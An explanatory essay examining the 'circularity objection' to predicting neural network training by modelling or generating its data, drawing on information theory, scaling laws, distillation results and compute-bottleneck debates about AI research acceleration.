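# Can a Model of the Data Replace the Data? The Circularity Objection to Predicting Neural Network Training by Simulation

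## What it means to model the data instead of sampling it

A neural network begins as a large set of numbers, its parameters, with more or less random values. Training changes them in many small steps, each of which makes the network a little better at predicting a batch of examples. Training the largest language models, programs that learn to continue text, takes an enormous amount of computation, so researchers would like to predict the result of a training run before starting it. One idea is to build a model of the training data and use that to make the prediction. The circularity objection holds that building this model would take most of the work of training the network. What a network learns depends on the statistics of its data, so the model has to capture them faithfully, and a model that did would contain about as much information as the trained network.

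Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model would improve with a new way of encoding the positions of words. The usual method is to train the model with and without the change and compare the results. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes how his team did this for several well-known changes, using a scaled-down version of GPT-2 (an OpenAI language model from 2019) with about 165 million parameters. They expressed each result as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the unchanged model would need to do equally well. RoPE (a position encoding), layer normalisation (which keeps the signals inside the network in a steady range) and FlashAttention (a faster routine for relating words to one another) together gave a gain of about 3.5. The researcher would rather calculate such a gain than do the training runs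 needed to measure it.

The architecture alone does not settle the answer. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several universities, demonstrates this fairly cleanly. It compares three models of about 600 million parameters that differ only in the text they learned from. One learned from artificial questions, reasoning and answers generated from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles, another from English Wikipedia itself, and the third from educational PDF documents. The Wikipedia and PDF models could not produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question until they had a short extra round of training on conversations and exam questions. After that they still trailed the first model by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. The extra round makes the comparison slightly uneven, but in favour of the two models that did worse.

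The team also retrained the leading model on the same corpus minus its written-out reasoning. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed (41.8% against 42.2%), while open-ended accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, mostly on truthfulness and specialist reasoning. So a feature of the data can matter for one question about a learner and hardly at all for another. The researcher with the new position encoding also can't assume that it helps equally on every corpus. Josephson lists this as one of the limits of his own experiments, because his team held the data fixed.

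### Loss in a world of three words

The data distribution is the probability of each possible example occurring in the source of the training data. A generator is any program, whether a trained model or a set of hand-written rules, that produces artificial examples meant to resemble that distribution. The learner is the network whose training someone wants to predict.

Now imagine a source that emits single words from a vocabulary of three, and two models that try to match it.

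| Word | Real probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| sun | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to real data, and lower is better. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. The loss on a word is 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, and 2 bits if the model gave it 1/4. A model with the right probabilities would have an average loss of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits per word. No model can do better on average, because the source is random. Model A swaps the probabilities of rain and sun, so its average loss is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.75 bits. The extra 0.25 bits are its excess loss, the difference between its cross-entropy and the lowest value any model could reach on that data.

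KL divergence is the more general name for this quantity, the excess loss from using one distribution, Q, to predict samples from another, P. It is the sum over all examples x of P(x) × log₂[P(x)/Q(x)], and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Its value depends on which distribution is used to predict the other. Model B gives snow no probability, so its loss is infinite the first time real snow appears. When the real distribution is used to predict Model B's output instead, the divergence is only 0.5 bits, since every word Model B emits is an ordinary one. A generator's output can therefore look normal to anyone who reads it even when the generator is a very poor description of the source, because of what it leaves out.

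Unlike this toy, real language models predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and nobody knows the floor for real text. Researchers can measure a model's cross-entropy on English text, but they can only estimate how much of it is excess. Floors also differ between corpora, so a lower loss on one corpus than on another need not mean that the model learned more. For this reason, the comparison in *It's All Training* uses tests instead of loss.

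A learning curve shows the learner's test loss, its loss on examples it never saw in training, as a function of the amount of training data. If the learner in the three-word world just counts words, adding one to each count so that no word gets probability zero, its average excess loss after n words is close to 1.44/n bits once n is reasonably large. That is about 0.014 bits after 100 words and 0.0014 after 1,000.

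### Two uses of a data model

That curve comes from a calculation, and nobody ran the counting learner to get it. A standard statistical approximation gives the curve from the learning rule and the size of the vocabulary. (The probabilities of the three words drop out of this approximation, although the 1.5-bit floor depends on them.) A researcher with a model of the data can calculate the outcome of training in this way, or can use the model to generate artificial examples and train the learner on them. The two methods are easy to confuse because both replace the corpus with a model of it, but only the calculation removes the need for a training run.

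For a real network the calculation is much harder. It needs a theory of how the learner changes during training and a mathematically tractable description of the data distribution. A table was enough for three words, but the larger models in *It's All Training* have a vocabulary of 65,535 tokens. A table of pairs alone would need about 4.3 billion entries, and a table of whole paragraphs would need far more. Researchers therefore have to summarise the distribution, and the main question is how much a summary can omit before the prediction goes wrong. Some theorists try to use a few simple statistics of text to derive how fast loss falls.

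Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, mentions a brute force version in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which an unlimited supply of AI researchers could simulate any experiment by doing the network's arithmetic "in their heads." Forethought offers this as a toy example and immediately says that it is not feasible. It also wouldn't help, because a calculation is useful for predicting a training run only if it is shorter than the run, and AI systems that carried out every multiplication would use at least as much computation as the run itself. They would also still need the training data.

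### What artificial data cost

Training on artificial data still requires the full training run, plus the computation needed to generate the data. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, derives the amount of computation from the fact that a language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs). Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter. This takes two more matrix products of the same size, one for the parameters and one for the signals that earlier layers need, adding 4 FLOPs per parameter per token. Training a learner of N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs. Generating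 D tokens requires only forward passes, so a generator of G parameters uses about 2 × G × D.

The ratio of generation compute to training compute is G/(3N), where G is the generator's parameter count and N is the learner's. A generator as large as the learner therefore adds a third to the training compute. For a learner with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, that is 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on top of 1.2 × 10²⁰. A generator three times the learner's size doubles the total, and a generator with 12 billion parameters would multiply the total for a 600-million-parameter learner nearly eightfold if every token were new.

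The rule ignores attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, which requires a lot of compute for very long texts. It also underestimates how long generation takes, because a model that writes one token at a time spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory while the arithmetic units sit idle. However, several learners can share one artificial corpus, or one learner can read it twice, so the same generated text can support more training.

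The actual figures are sometimes above a third and sometimes below it. In *It's All Training*, the model that learned from artificial text used 843 GPU-hours for training (a GPU is the kind of processor on which such models run) and another 1,536 as its share of generating the text. The total is about two and a half times what the Wikipedia model used. The 1,536 GPU-hours are only a quarter of what it took to generate the corpus, because the team divided the total among four models. They also exclude more than 81,000 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that supplied the examples used to train the generators.

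A small generator takes a smaller share of the compute. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) used a generator with one billion parameters. Making the data, including training the generator, took 26.7% of the total compute for a learner with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. The share falls for larger learners, as the formula implies. Even so, the whole procedure used 5.0 times as much compute as repeating the available real text for the smaller learner, and 2.6 times as much for the larger one.

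The alternative is a stored corpus, which can be sampled by reading a file. Reading the file does not use it up. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that a laboratory does not need more data to run more experiments, because every experiment can use the same data.

Artificial text can apparently teach faster. The models in *It's All Training* came within a few points of an open competitor of similar size after training on far fewer tokens. This is a good reason to train on artificial text, but it makes such text a poor substitute for the original corpus when the question is what a model would have learned from that corpus.

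Apart from calculation, the only way to save compute is to do a much smaller run. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a run with a tenth of each uses 1% of the compute. Smaller runs work well on real data, but their results may not hold at full size.

### Where there is nothing to sample

Sampling data is easy only when a corpus exists, and for some questions none does. A company may want to know how a model would learn from the requests of users it does not have yet. Forethought expects that even after AI systems become very good at AI research, their developers would at first lack data on how people do most jobs. They might have many finished financial models, for instance, but no record of the steps an analyst takes to build one. Firms that own such records may refuse to share them. Data would also be missing for newly invented techniques.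 Today's models learned about existing methods from millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code, but no such material would exist for a method that an AI system invented last week.

Rare events are an intermediate case. If something appears in one document out of a million, a researcher who wants a thousand instances has to search a billion documents. A generator that could write them on demand would be very useful, but it would have to get them right. Researchers can compare generated rare events with at least a few real instances, but they have none for data from the future, and any error in the builder's expectations ends up in the generated text.

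### Why experiment compute is in dispute

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by You (2025) that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. This matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware, because millions of automated researchers would still have to wait for time on the same processors.

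Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has published much of the case that the queue will matter. One argument comes from economics. In American manufacturing, labour and capital are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. If AI research behaved the same way, an infinite supply of researchers with fixed compute could speed up progress only about sixfold, according to Forethought's reconstruction of the argument. The other argument is that small experiments can mislead. An essay in Epoch's newsletter discusses an experiment in which the Transformer, the architecture of current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOPs of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Small runs understate an advance like that, and they can also make ideas that later fail look promising. In a guest piece for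 the same newsletter, Josephson found that the largest historical gains, of 10 to 50 times, appeared only with a great deal of compute. The first essay leans towards strong bottlenecks but calls the evidence shaky, because the experiment stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, some five orders of magnitude short of the models at issue.

Forethought replies that research needs experiments, and that compute is only the means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same processors can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Over the past decade, the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models, and Forethought sees no sign that this slowed progress, which counts against the view that only experiments of that size matter. Abundant AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and extrapolate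 from small ones, options with no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Forethought thinks a ceiling of about thirtyfold or higher is more likely than one of sixfold. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed, with high uncertainty, that the speed-up would be between 2 and 20 times.

The two camps' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. The Epoch essay gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year, and Forethought gives 10 to 40%. Measurement has not shown which camp is right. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to estimate how far research labour can replace compute. Labour and compute looked like substitutes in one version of their model and like strong complements in a version that counts frontier-scale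 experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Most of the ways to save compute on Forethought's list still involve training something, even if the runs are smaller or better chosen. A researcher who could calculate the result of training from a model of the data would get experimental results by reasoning instead, so a fixed stock of processors would limit research much less. Whether this is possible depends on what the model of the data has to contain and what it takes to build.

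## The objection: a faithful generator must already know what the network learns

Nobody seems to have published the circularity objection as one complete argument, but its parts are easy to find in statistics, information theory and research on artificial training data. Together they form an argument with six premises. Both sides accept the first, but each of the other five is disputed.

1. What a network learns depends on the statistics of its training data.
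2. A prediction of a training run has to get the whole result right, meaning the full learning curve and everything the network can do at the end. Supporters of targeted fidelity deny this. They want accuracy only in those respects that affect the answer to one research question.
3. To get the result right, a generator must reproduce every statistical pattern that the learner would pick up from the real data. The case for partial simulators, which reproduce some chosen statistics and ignore the rest, is that a learner may train in nearly the same way without the others.
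4. A generator that reproduces all these patterns must know the data at least as well as the trained learner does. Against this, one can argue that producing realistic examples takes less knowledge than predicting them.
5. The generator has to contain all of that knowledge itself. A verifier, which accepts, rejects or reweights generated examples, would make this unnecessary if it could correct a weak generator's mistakes.
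6. Building such a generator takes at least as much data and computation as training the learner. This is false for anyone who already has a strong enough model and can reuse it.

If all six premises hold, predicting a training run by simulation saves nothing.

In premise 4, one model knows the data as well as another if its cross-entropy loss on real data is as low. The difficulty is much the same however the researcher uses the generator. A researcher who calculates the outcome from a summary of the data, without training anything, still can't work out when the learner would pick up a pattern that the summary omits.

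*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind premise 4. The process that generated the data is a perfect model of itself, so no model can have a lower expected loss, and training can only bring a learner closer to that process. The paper disputes the common conclusion that a learner therefore can't find structure that the process did not use. Much of the case for easy generation depends on whether the paper is right.

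### A gap of 0.1 nats

Suppose a learner reaches a loss of 2.0 nats per token on real text, and the generator meant to simulate its training data reaches only 2.1. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The gap looks trivial, since a model at 2.0 nats is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens, and a model at 2.1 nats among 8.2.

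Let q and g be the probabilities that the learner and the generator assign to a passage. The log-ratio, log q − log g, is positive when the learner predicts the passage better. On real text, its average is the generator's loss minus the learner's, 2.1 − 2.0 = +0.1 nats per token. On text that the generator wrote, its average is minus the learner's excess loss on that text (the KL divergence from g to q), so it is at most zero. Over 1,000 tokens, the mean is therefore +100 nats for real text and at most 0 for generated text, a difference of at least 100 nats. A log-ratio of 100 nats means that the learner assigns the passage about 10⁴³ times the probability that the generator does.

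So the learner has picked up structure in real text that the generator lacks. A researcher can also use the log-ratio as a distinguisher, a procedure for telling generated examples from real ones. Its accuracy depends on both the means and the spread of the log-ratios. If the log-ratios varied independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 nat (an invented figure), and generated text averaged exactly zero, a cut-off halfway between the means would sort about 69% of 100-token passages correctly and about 94% of 1,000-token passages. Real tokens aren't independent, so the percentages would differ, but small errors tend to add up over a long text.

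Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, prove a version that assumes nothing about the spread. It requires only that the two models' probabilities for the same example never differ by more than a factor C. The log-ratio then gives a distinguisher whose advantage is at least the gap in loss divided by 2 log C. The advantage is the rate at which it labels real examples "real" minus the rate at which it labels generated ones "real". This guarantee is weak for long texts. If the probabilities for a single token could differ by a factor of up to 7.4 (2 nats), log C for a 1,000-token passage would be 2,000, and a loss gap of 100 nats would guarantee an advantage of 100/4,000, or 2.5 percentage points. Longer passages don't raise it, because log C grows as fast as the gap.

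The same paper proves a converse. If a distinguisher has an advantage of a over some generator, then lowering the probability of the examples it flags reduces the generator's loss by at least a²/2. Any detectable flaw in a generator can therefore be used to build a better predictor. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a related theorem about recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. When a language model's next-token loss is close enough to the minimum, no recurrent network of bounded size can tell the model's output from the training text over a window of fixed length.

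Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wanted to explain why GANs, which train a generator against a network that tries to tell its output from real data, never caught on for text. Their practical advice comes close to the circularity objection. Someone who can build a network that tells the generator's text from real text can use it to build a larger language model with a lower loss, and might as well have trained the larger model from the start.

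They also give an example in which the model with the lowest loss does not produce the most realistic output. Suppose the only available models of human age are uniform distributions from zero to some maximum. The model with the lowest loss must extend to the age of the oldest living person, 119 when they wrote, because any lower maximum would give that person probability zero. But about one in six of the people it generates is a centenarian, which makes its output easy to distinguish from real data. A lower maximum would look more like a real population but have infinite loss. The link between loss and detectability is only reliable when the models are about as flexible as the distinguishers. This is probably a fair assumption when both are large neural networks, but a poor one when the generator is made of hand-written rules.

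A learner that trains only on the output of g tends towards g as the amount of generated text grows, because g is the best possible predictor of its own output. The learner's loss on real text therefore tends towards 2.1, so the run can't show how q would get from 2.1 to 2.0. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula to a large set of experiments in which a student network learned to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. In the formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a term for how well the student can mimic the teacher, and this term vanishes for an unlimited student with unlimited data. Some students did beat their teachers, so the teacher's loss is not a strict floor for a limited student, but those exceptions would be a poor basis for a forecast.

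### What a better generator would cost

A researcher could respond by training a better generator, and the learning curve gives a rough idea of how much data that would take. Suppose the generator is also a network that learns from real text, with the same learning curve as the learner. If excess loss falls as P⁻ᵃ, where P is the number of training tokens and a is the scaling exponent, then a generator with a tenth of the learner's excess loss needs 10^(1/a) times as much data. In the three-word world a was 1, so ten times as much data would be enough.

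For language the exponent is much smaller. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, obtain 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.141 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With these exponents the required data grow very quickly:

| Generator's excess loss, relative to the learner's | Data needed with a = 0.185 | Data needed with a = 0.141 |
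|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 × | 1 × |
| One half | 42 × | 140 × |
| One fifth | 6,000 × | 91,000 × |
| One tenth | 250,000 × | 12 million × |

If the generator is as large as the learner, its training compute grows by the same factors.

These multiples are a rough estimate that applies the published exponents to a question Cagnetta and colleagues do not ask. The uncertainty in the exponents alone puts the multiple for a tenth of the excess loss between about 110,000 and 650,000 for TinyStories, and between about 1 million and more than 400 million for WikiText. The estimate also assumes that only data limit the two networks, not parameters or computation, and that the power law continues for five to seven orders of magnitude beyond the learner's own data. The exponents come from experiments over a limited range, in which the networks could use only a few tens of preceding tokens, and Cagnetta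 and colleagues leave open whether the same law holds for corpora of trillions of tokens. A generator that learned more efficiently would be on a lower curve and need less data. The exact multiples are therefore unreliable, but with exponents this small, even halving the excess loss takes many times more data.

The figure of a tenth is also a choice. The generator's excess loss should be small next to the learner's because the two errors add up, at least in a simple model that Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) analyse in *A Tale of Tails*. Their source emits items whose frequencies fall as a power of their rank, roughly as word frequencies do. The learner memorises the right answer for each item in its training data and fails on all the others. The generator is a table of how often each item occurred among T₀ real samples, so it usually lacks items rarer than about one in T₀. A learner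 that trains on T samples from this table has a test error on the real source of roughly T⁻ᶜ + T₀⁻ᶜ, where c depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. The first term is the learner's ordinary error, and the second comes from items missing from the table. In one of their illustrations c is 1/3, so the second term is a tenth of the first when T₀ is a thousand times T.

### Why more generated text doesn't help

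A researcher cannot make up for a mediocre generator by sampling much more from it. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies the theorem to training. Let X be the real source, D the data collected from it, and Z the network trained on D. If training uses no other information about X, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

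The information that D and Z jointly carry about X equals both I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) and I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z), where the bar means "given". The term I(X; Z | D) is zero because Z adds no information about X once D is known. So I(X; Z) equals I(X; D) minus I(X; D | Z). Since I(X; D | Z) is never negative, I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D).

Simulation lengthens the chain, which now runs from the real source to the generator's training data, the generator, the artificial text and then the learner. At each step, the information about the source can only stay the same or fall. Suppose a generator for the three-word world learned from ten words, none of which was snow, as happens about 6% of the time. A learner could read a million words of the generator's output and learn no more about the frequency of snow than it could from those ten words. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies the same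 reasoning to language models, where the teacher's training data limit what its samples can convey.

The limit also applies when a model trains on its own output round after round. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that inferred from a conversation what the user wanted and decided whether a reply met those wishes. They retrained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer each time, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable, so nobody could have noticed the drift from a single round. This is an anecdote from unfinished work, without published numbers, but it fits the theorem well.

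The inequality gives premise 4 some independent support, since a generator with less information about the source than the fully trained learner can't by itself produce that learner. It doesn't support the claim about compute, because a file containing the whole corpus carries all the information in D, and sampling from it takes almost no compute.

There are two other reasons not to rely too heavily on the theorem. First, mutual information ignores computation. As Finzi and colleagues stress, an observer with limited computing power may learn a lot from data that add no information in this sense. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) supports this, reporting that a model can improve by training on paraphrases written by a generator of its own size. Second, the theorem assumes that training uses nothing else that bears on X. If an outside signal S influences which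 examples the learner sees, the bound rises to I(X; D) + I(X; S | D). A program that runs generated code and discards whatever fails provides such a signal, and it can add information that neither the generator nor its training data contained.

### The generator has to be ahead only at the stage under study

A generator can be useful without matching the finished network or the real source. It should be compared with the learner at the point in training that the researcher wants to study. A learner starts with a very high loss, so even a modest generator is far ahead of it for some time. In the formula from *A Tale of Tails*, the learner's error falls almost as it would on real data while T is much smaller than T₀, then levels off as T approaches T₀, and further samples stop helping. Dohmatob and colleagues saw a similar flattening when they fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model from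 Meta, on text generated by another copy of it. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) finds extra error in regression (fitting a function to examples) even when the labels contain no noise, because the generator had too little data to capture the true function.

The table of data multiples can also be used in reverse, to find how many tokens a learner can train on before a given generator is no longer accurate enough. Suppose the generator learned from 10 trillion tokens, and both it and the learner follow the same loss curve, with the TinyStories exponent. The generator's excess loss would be less than a tenth of the learner's for only about the learner's first 40 million tokens, and less than half for the first 240 billion. Whether the generator is good enough therefore depends heavily on how much distortion the researcher can tolerate, and nobody has measured how a given excess loss in the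 generator distorts the loss curve of a large language model.

These figures may be too pessimistic. The generator in *A Tale of Tails* is a table of real samples, so drawing from it is the same as drawing from a stored corpus with replacement. If the learner takes a tenth as many samples as the table holds, only about one draw in twenty repeats an earlier one, and the rest are as good as fresh data. With c at 1/3, the learner's error would be less than 2% above what real data would give. Yet the rule that the generator's part of the error should be a tenth of the learner's would require a table a hundred times larger. The table is an almost perfect source of data for short runs, even though it has infinite loss as a predictor because it gives probability zero to anything it doesn't contain.

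This is a counterexample to premise 4 as it stands, and shows that low loss is sufficient for a good generator but not always necessary. However, it doesn't save any work, because the table is just the corpus, and someone had to collect ten real samples for each one that the learner uses. A neural generator has to write new text instead of repeating old text, so it can't use this method unless it memorises its training data.

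A generator can also be too weak for the early stage. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) includes a test in which language models trained first on artificial text and then on a fixed amount of WikiText. Text from a good teacher lowered the final loss, but text from a poor one raised it, and the later training on real text did not correct this. Errors from early training can therefore persist, so using a poor generator in the opening phase may also affect the later part of the curve.

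### Reusing a model that already exists

Researchers often don't have to build a generator for the experiment, although Premise 6 assumes they do. Strong language models already exist, and a learner with a few hundred million parameters will never come near their loss on ordinary text. Their training is already paid for, and the same model can supply data for any number of experiments.

Busbridge and colleagues at Apple and Oxford compared networks that learned from a teacher network with networks that learned from real text, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. When a teacher already existed, or was going to serve many students, learning from it was more efficient than learning from real text up to some level of compute, which was higher for larger students. When the compute budget had to cover training a teacher for a single student,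 the student always ended with a higher loss than a network that used the whole budget to train on real text. Busbridge and colleagues remark that any other result would have been surprising, because it would mean that training through a teacher beats minimising the loss directly. Their aim was to make good small models, not to forecast training, but the same reasoning implies that a researcher who trains a generator to predict one run would do better to use that compute for the run itself.

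Reusing an existing model as the generator therefore answers premise 6 for small learners. It helps less with the larger aim of avoiding expensive training runs, because the learner still has to train. For ordinary text, a stored corpus can also supply the training data without the generator's errors. Where no corpus exists, the existing model probably had little to learn from either, so there is less reason to trust it.

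A stronger generator also isn't always better. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student's loss falls as the teacher improves, up to a point, and then rises because the student can no longer match the teacher. They trained students on the teacher's probabilities, and the effect may differ for learners that see only sampled text. Still, a researcher whose generator is much stronger than the learner can't assume that the resulting learning curve matches the one real data would have produced.

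The reply fails completely for a learner that is meant to match or exceed the best existing model. *SERA* (2026), which trains coding agents on solutions written by stronger models, acknowledges this limit. Its students sometimes did slightly better than their teachers, but at the frontier there is no stronger teacher to learn from. A laboratory planning its largest model yet could use its previous one to simulate the early part of training. It would learn nothing about the last part of the curve, where the new model outperforms the old one, and that is presumably the part it wants to forecast.

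An existing model may be more useful for measuring the data than for generating text. To calculate their exponents, Cagnetta and colleagues needed to know how uncertain the next token is given the n tokens before it. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so they estimated this uncertainty from the losses of networks already trained on the same corpus. Several different architectures gave nearly the same value. One network is enough in principle, but someone must first train it on the real data.

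## First reply: generating data can take less knowledge than predicting it

The generators discussed so far were trained networks or tables of real samples. A generator can also be a short program that someone wrote by hand, and a learner may need far more knowledge to predict the program's output than the program itself contains. This challenges premise 4, that a faithful generator must contain at least as much knowledge of the data as the trained learner does.

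If loss is the measure of knowledge, the program that produced the data always passes this test. But the objection also depends on the claim that a faithful generator is hard to build, which follows only if low loss requires a large body of knowledge that someone has to collect. A short program can have the lowest possible loss while containing very little such knowledge.

### The author picks the culprit first

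Finzi and colleagues illustrate the point with a remark about murder mysteries that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made in 2019. A model that can predict the culprit's name when the book reveals it must have worked out from the evidence who did it. The author did not have to work this out, and may have chosen the murderer first and then planted clues to fit.

An author draws a hidden choice z from P(z) and then writes the text x according to P(x | z). A reader who wants the probability of the text has to calculate P(x) = Σ P(z) P(x | z), a sum over every hidden choice that could have led to it. If the hidden choice is which of six suspects is guilty, the sum has six terms. If it consists of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the author still makes only 100 decisions, but the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

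Computer graphics work the same way. A programmer places a red cube behind a glass sphere, and the software draws the scene. The programmer already knows the correct label for each object, but a vision network that receives only the picture has to infer the objects from the pixels. Variational autoencoders, a type of generative network, have an encoder that infers hidden causes from data and a decoder that turns hidden causes into data. Training uses both, but generating samples afterward requires only the decoder.

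### Generators and evaluators

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, made this asymmetry precise by distinguishing a generator, which turns random bits into samples, from an evaluator, which takes a sample and returns its probability. One of their examples is a circuit of OR gates. Each output bit is 1 if at least one of up to k hidden coin flips is 1, and the same flip can feed many outputs. Drawing a sample takes only one round of coin flips. But when k is 3 or more, calculating the exact probability of an output can be as hard as counting the solutions of a large logic puzzle, a problem with no known efficient method.

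Yet a researcher can recover the circuit from its samples. An output bit is 0 only if all its flips are 0, so if two outputs are each 0 a quarter of the time, each depends on two flips. If both are 0 together an eighth of the time, they depend on three flips in total, so they share one. Kearns and colleagues extend this method to larger groups of outputs and prove that it almost always reconstructs the circuit exactly, in a manageable time as long as k is small.

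This is a stronger counterexample than the mystery novel because the researcher learns the generator from data rather than having to know it in advance. Multiplying a perfect next-token predictor's probabilities for each token in a string would give the string's exact probability. So if this kind of counting is as hard as most computer scientists believe, no efficient network can perfectly predict the outputs of all such circuits. But this result concerns exact probabilities in the worst case, and a network might still come close to the minimum loss on typical samples.

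Kearns and colleagues also describe a generator that makes new examples from old ones it can't classify. Each example is a number y with a large number N, the product of two secret primes. With some fixed probability, y is a square modulo N (the remainder when a square number is divided by N). Otherwise it is a kind of non-square that no known efficient method can tell from a square. The generator stores a sample of real examples, picks one at random and multiplies its y by a random square. The product is a square exactly when the original y was. The generator therefore produces new examples with nearly the right proportion of squares, although it can't tell squares from non-squares, which an evaluator would have to do.

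Paraphrasing may work a bit like this. A paraphrase of a witness statement is as true or false as the original, even if the person who rewrote it doesn't know which it is. A generator that paraphrases a stored corpus could therefore preserve some patterns it could not have predicted.

Generation can also be the harder task. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes a class of distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but not a generator.

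### Structure and noise for a limited observer

To capture these differences, which the data processing inequality ignores, Finzi and colleagues define two quantities that depend on how much computation the observer can use. Imagine sending someone a dataset X in the form of a program that predicts it, plus the extra bits needed to correct the program's predictions. The program must be able to draw samples and to compute the probability of any example, both within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that makes the whole message shortest:

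P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, E is the average over possible datasets, and the minimum is over all programs that meet the time limit. The epiplexity of X, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the best program, and measures the structure that an observer can find within the time limit. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the average length of the corrections, and measures what still looks random to that observer.

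A long series of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign each side a probability of one half. A strictly alternating series of zeros and ones has little of either. The definition also shows how a learner can need a much longer program than the one that generated the data. The learner's program, P*, has to compute probabilities, which the generating program may be unable to do in the time allowed.

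Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler method measures the area between the network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls a long way over a long period, the network has absorbed a lot of structure. The counting learner in the three-word world absorbs only about 6 bits from its first 1,000 words, and those words contain about 1,500 bits of randomness.

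*Requential Coding* (2026) describes the more rigorous method, which trains a teacher on real data and a student on text sampled from the teacher as the teacher learns. It estimates epiplexity by summing the KL divergences from teacher to student over all training steps, and takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. With either method, measuring a dataset's epiplexity requires a training run, so the measurement can explain a learning curve but can't replace the run that produced the curve.

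Pseudorandom generators are an extreme case of a short program whose output looks complicated. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose one turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that observer the output contains only 256 bits of uncertainty. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to zero. A learner with the same time limit would therefore gain almost nothing from training on the output. The theorem assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

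### Three rules and three loss curves

Other short programs produce data that contain a lot to learn. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so a rule takes eight bits to specify, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps after a given starting state, and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of output.

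| Rule | What each cell does | What the loss did | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Becomes 1 if either its left neighbour is 1, or it or its right neighbour is 1, but not both | Did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Flips if at least one neighbour is 1 | Fell slowly and kept falling | Medium | High |

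Rule 15 is easy because after 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the row has simply moved 48 places to the right, so a network only has to learn to copy each cell from 48 places to the left. After 48 steps of rule 30, a network of this size can't distinguish the row from noise. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a network can learn more and more of them.

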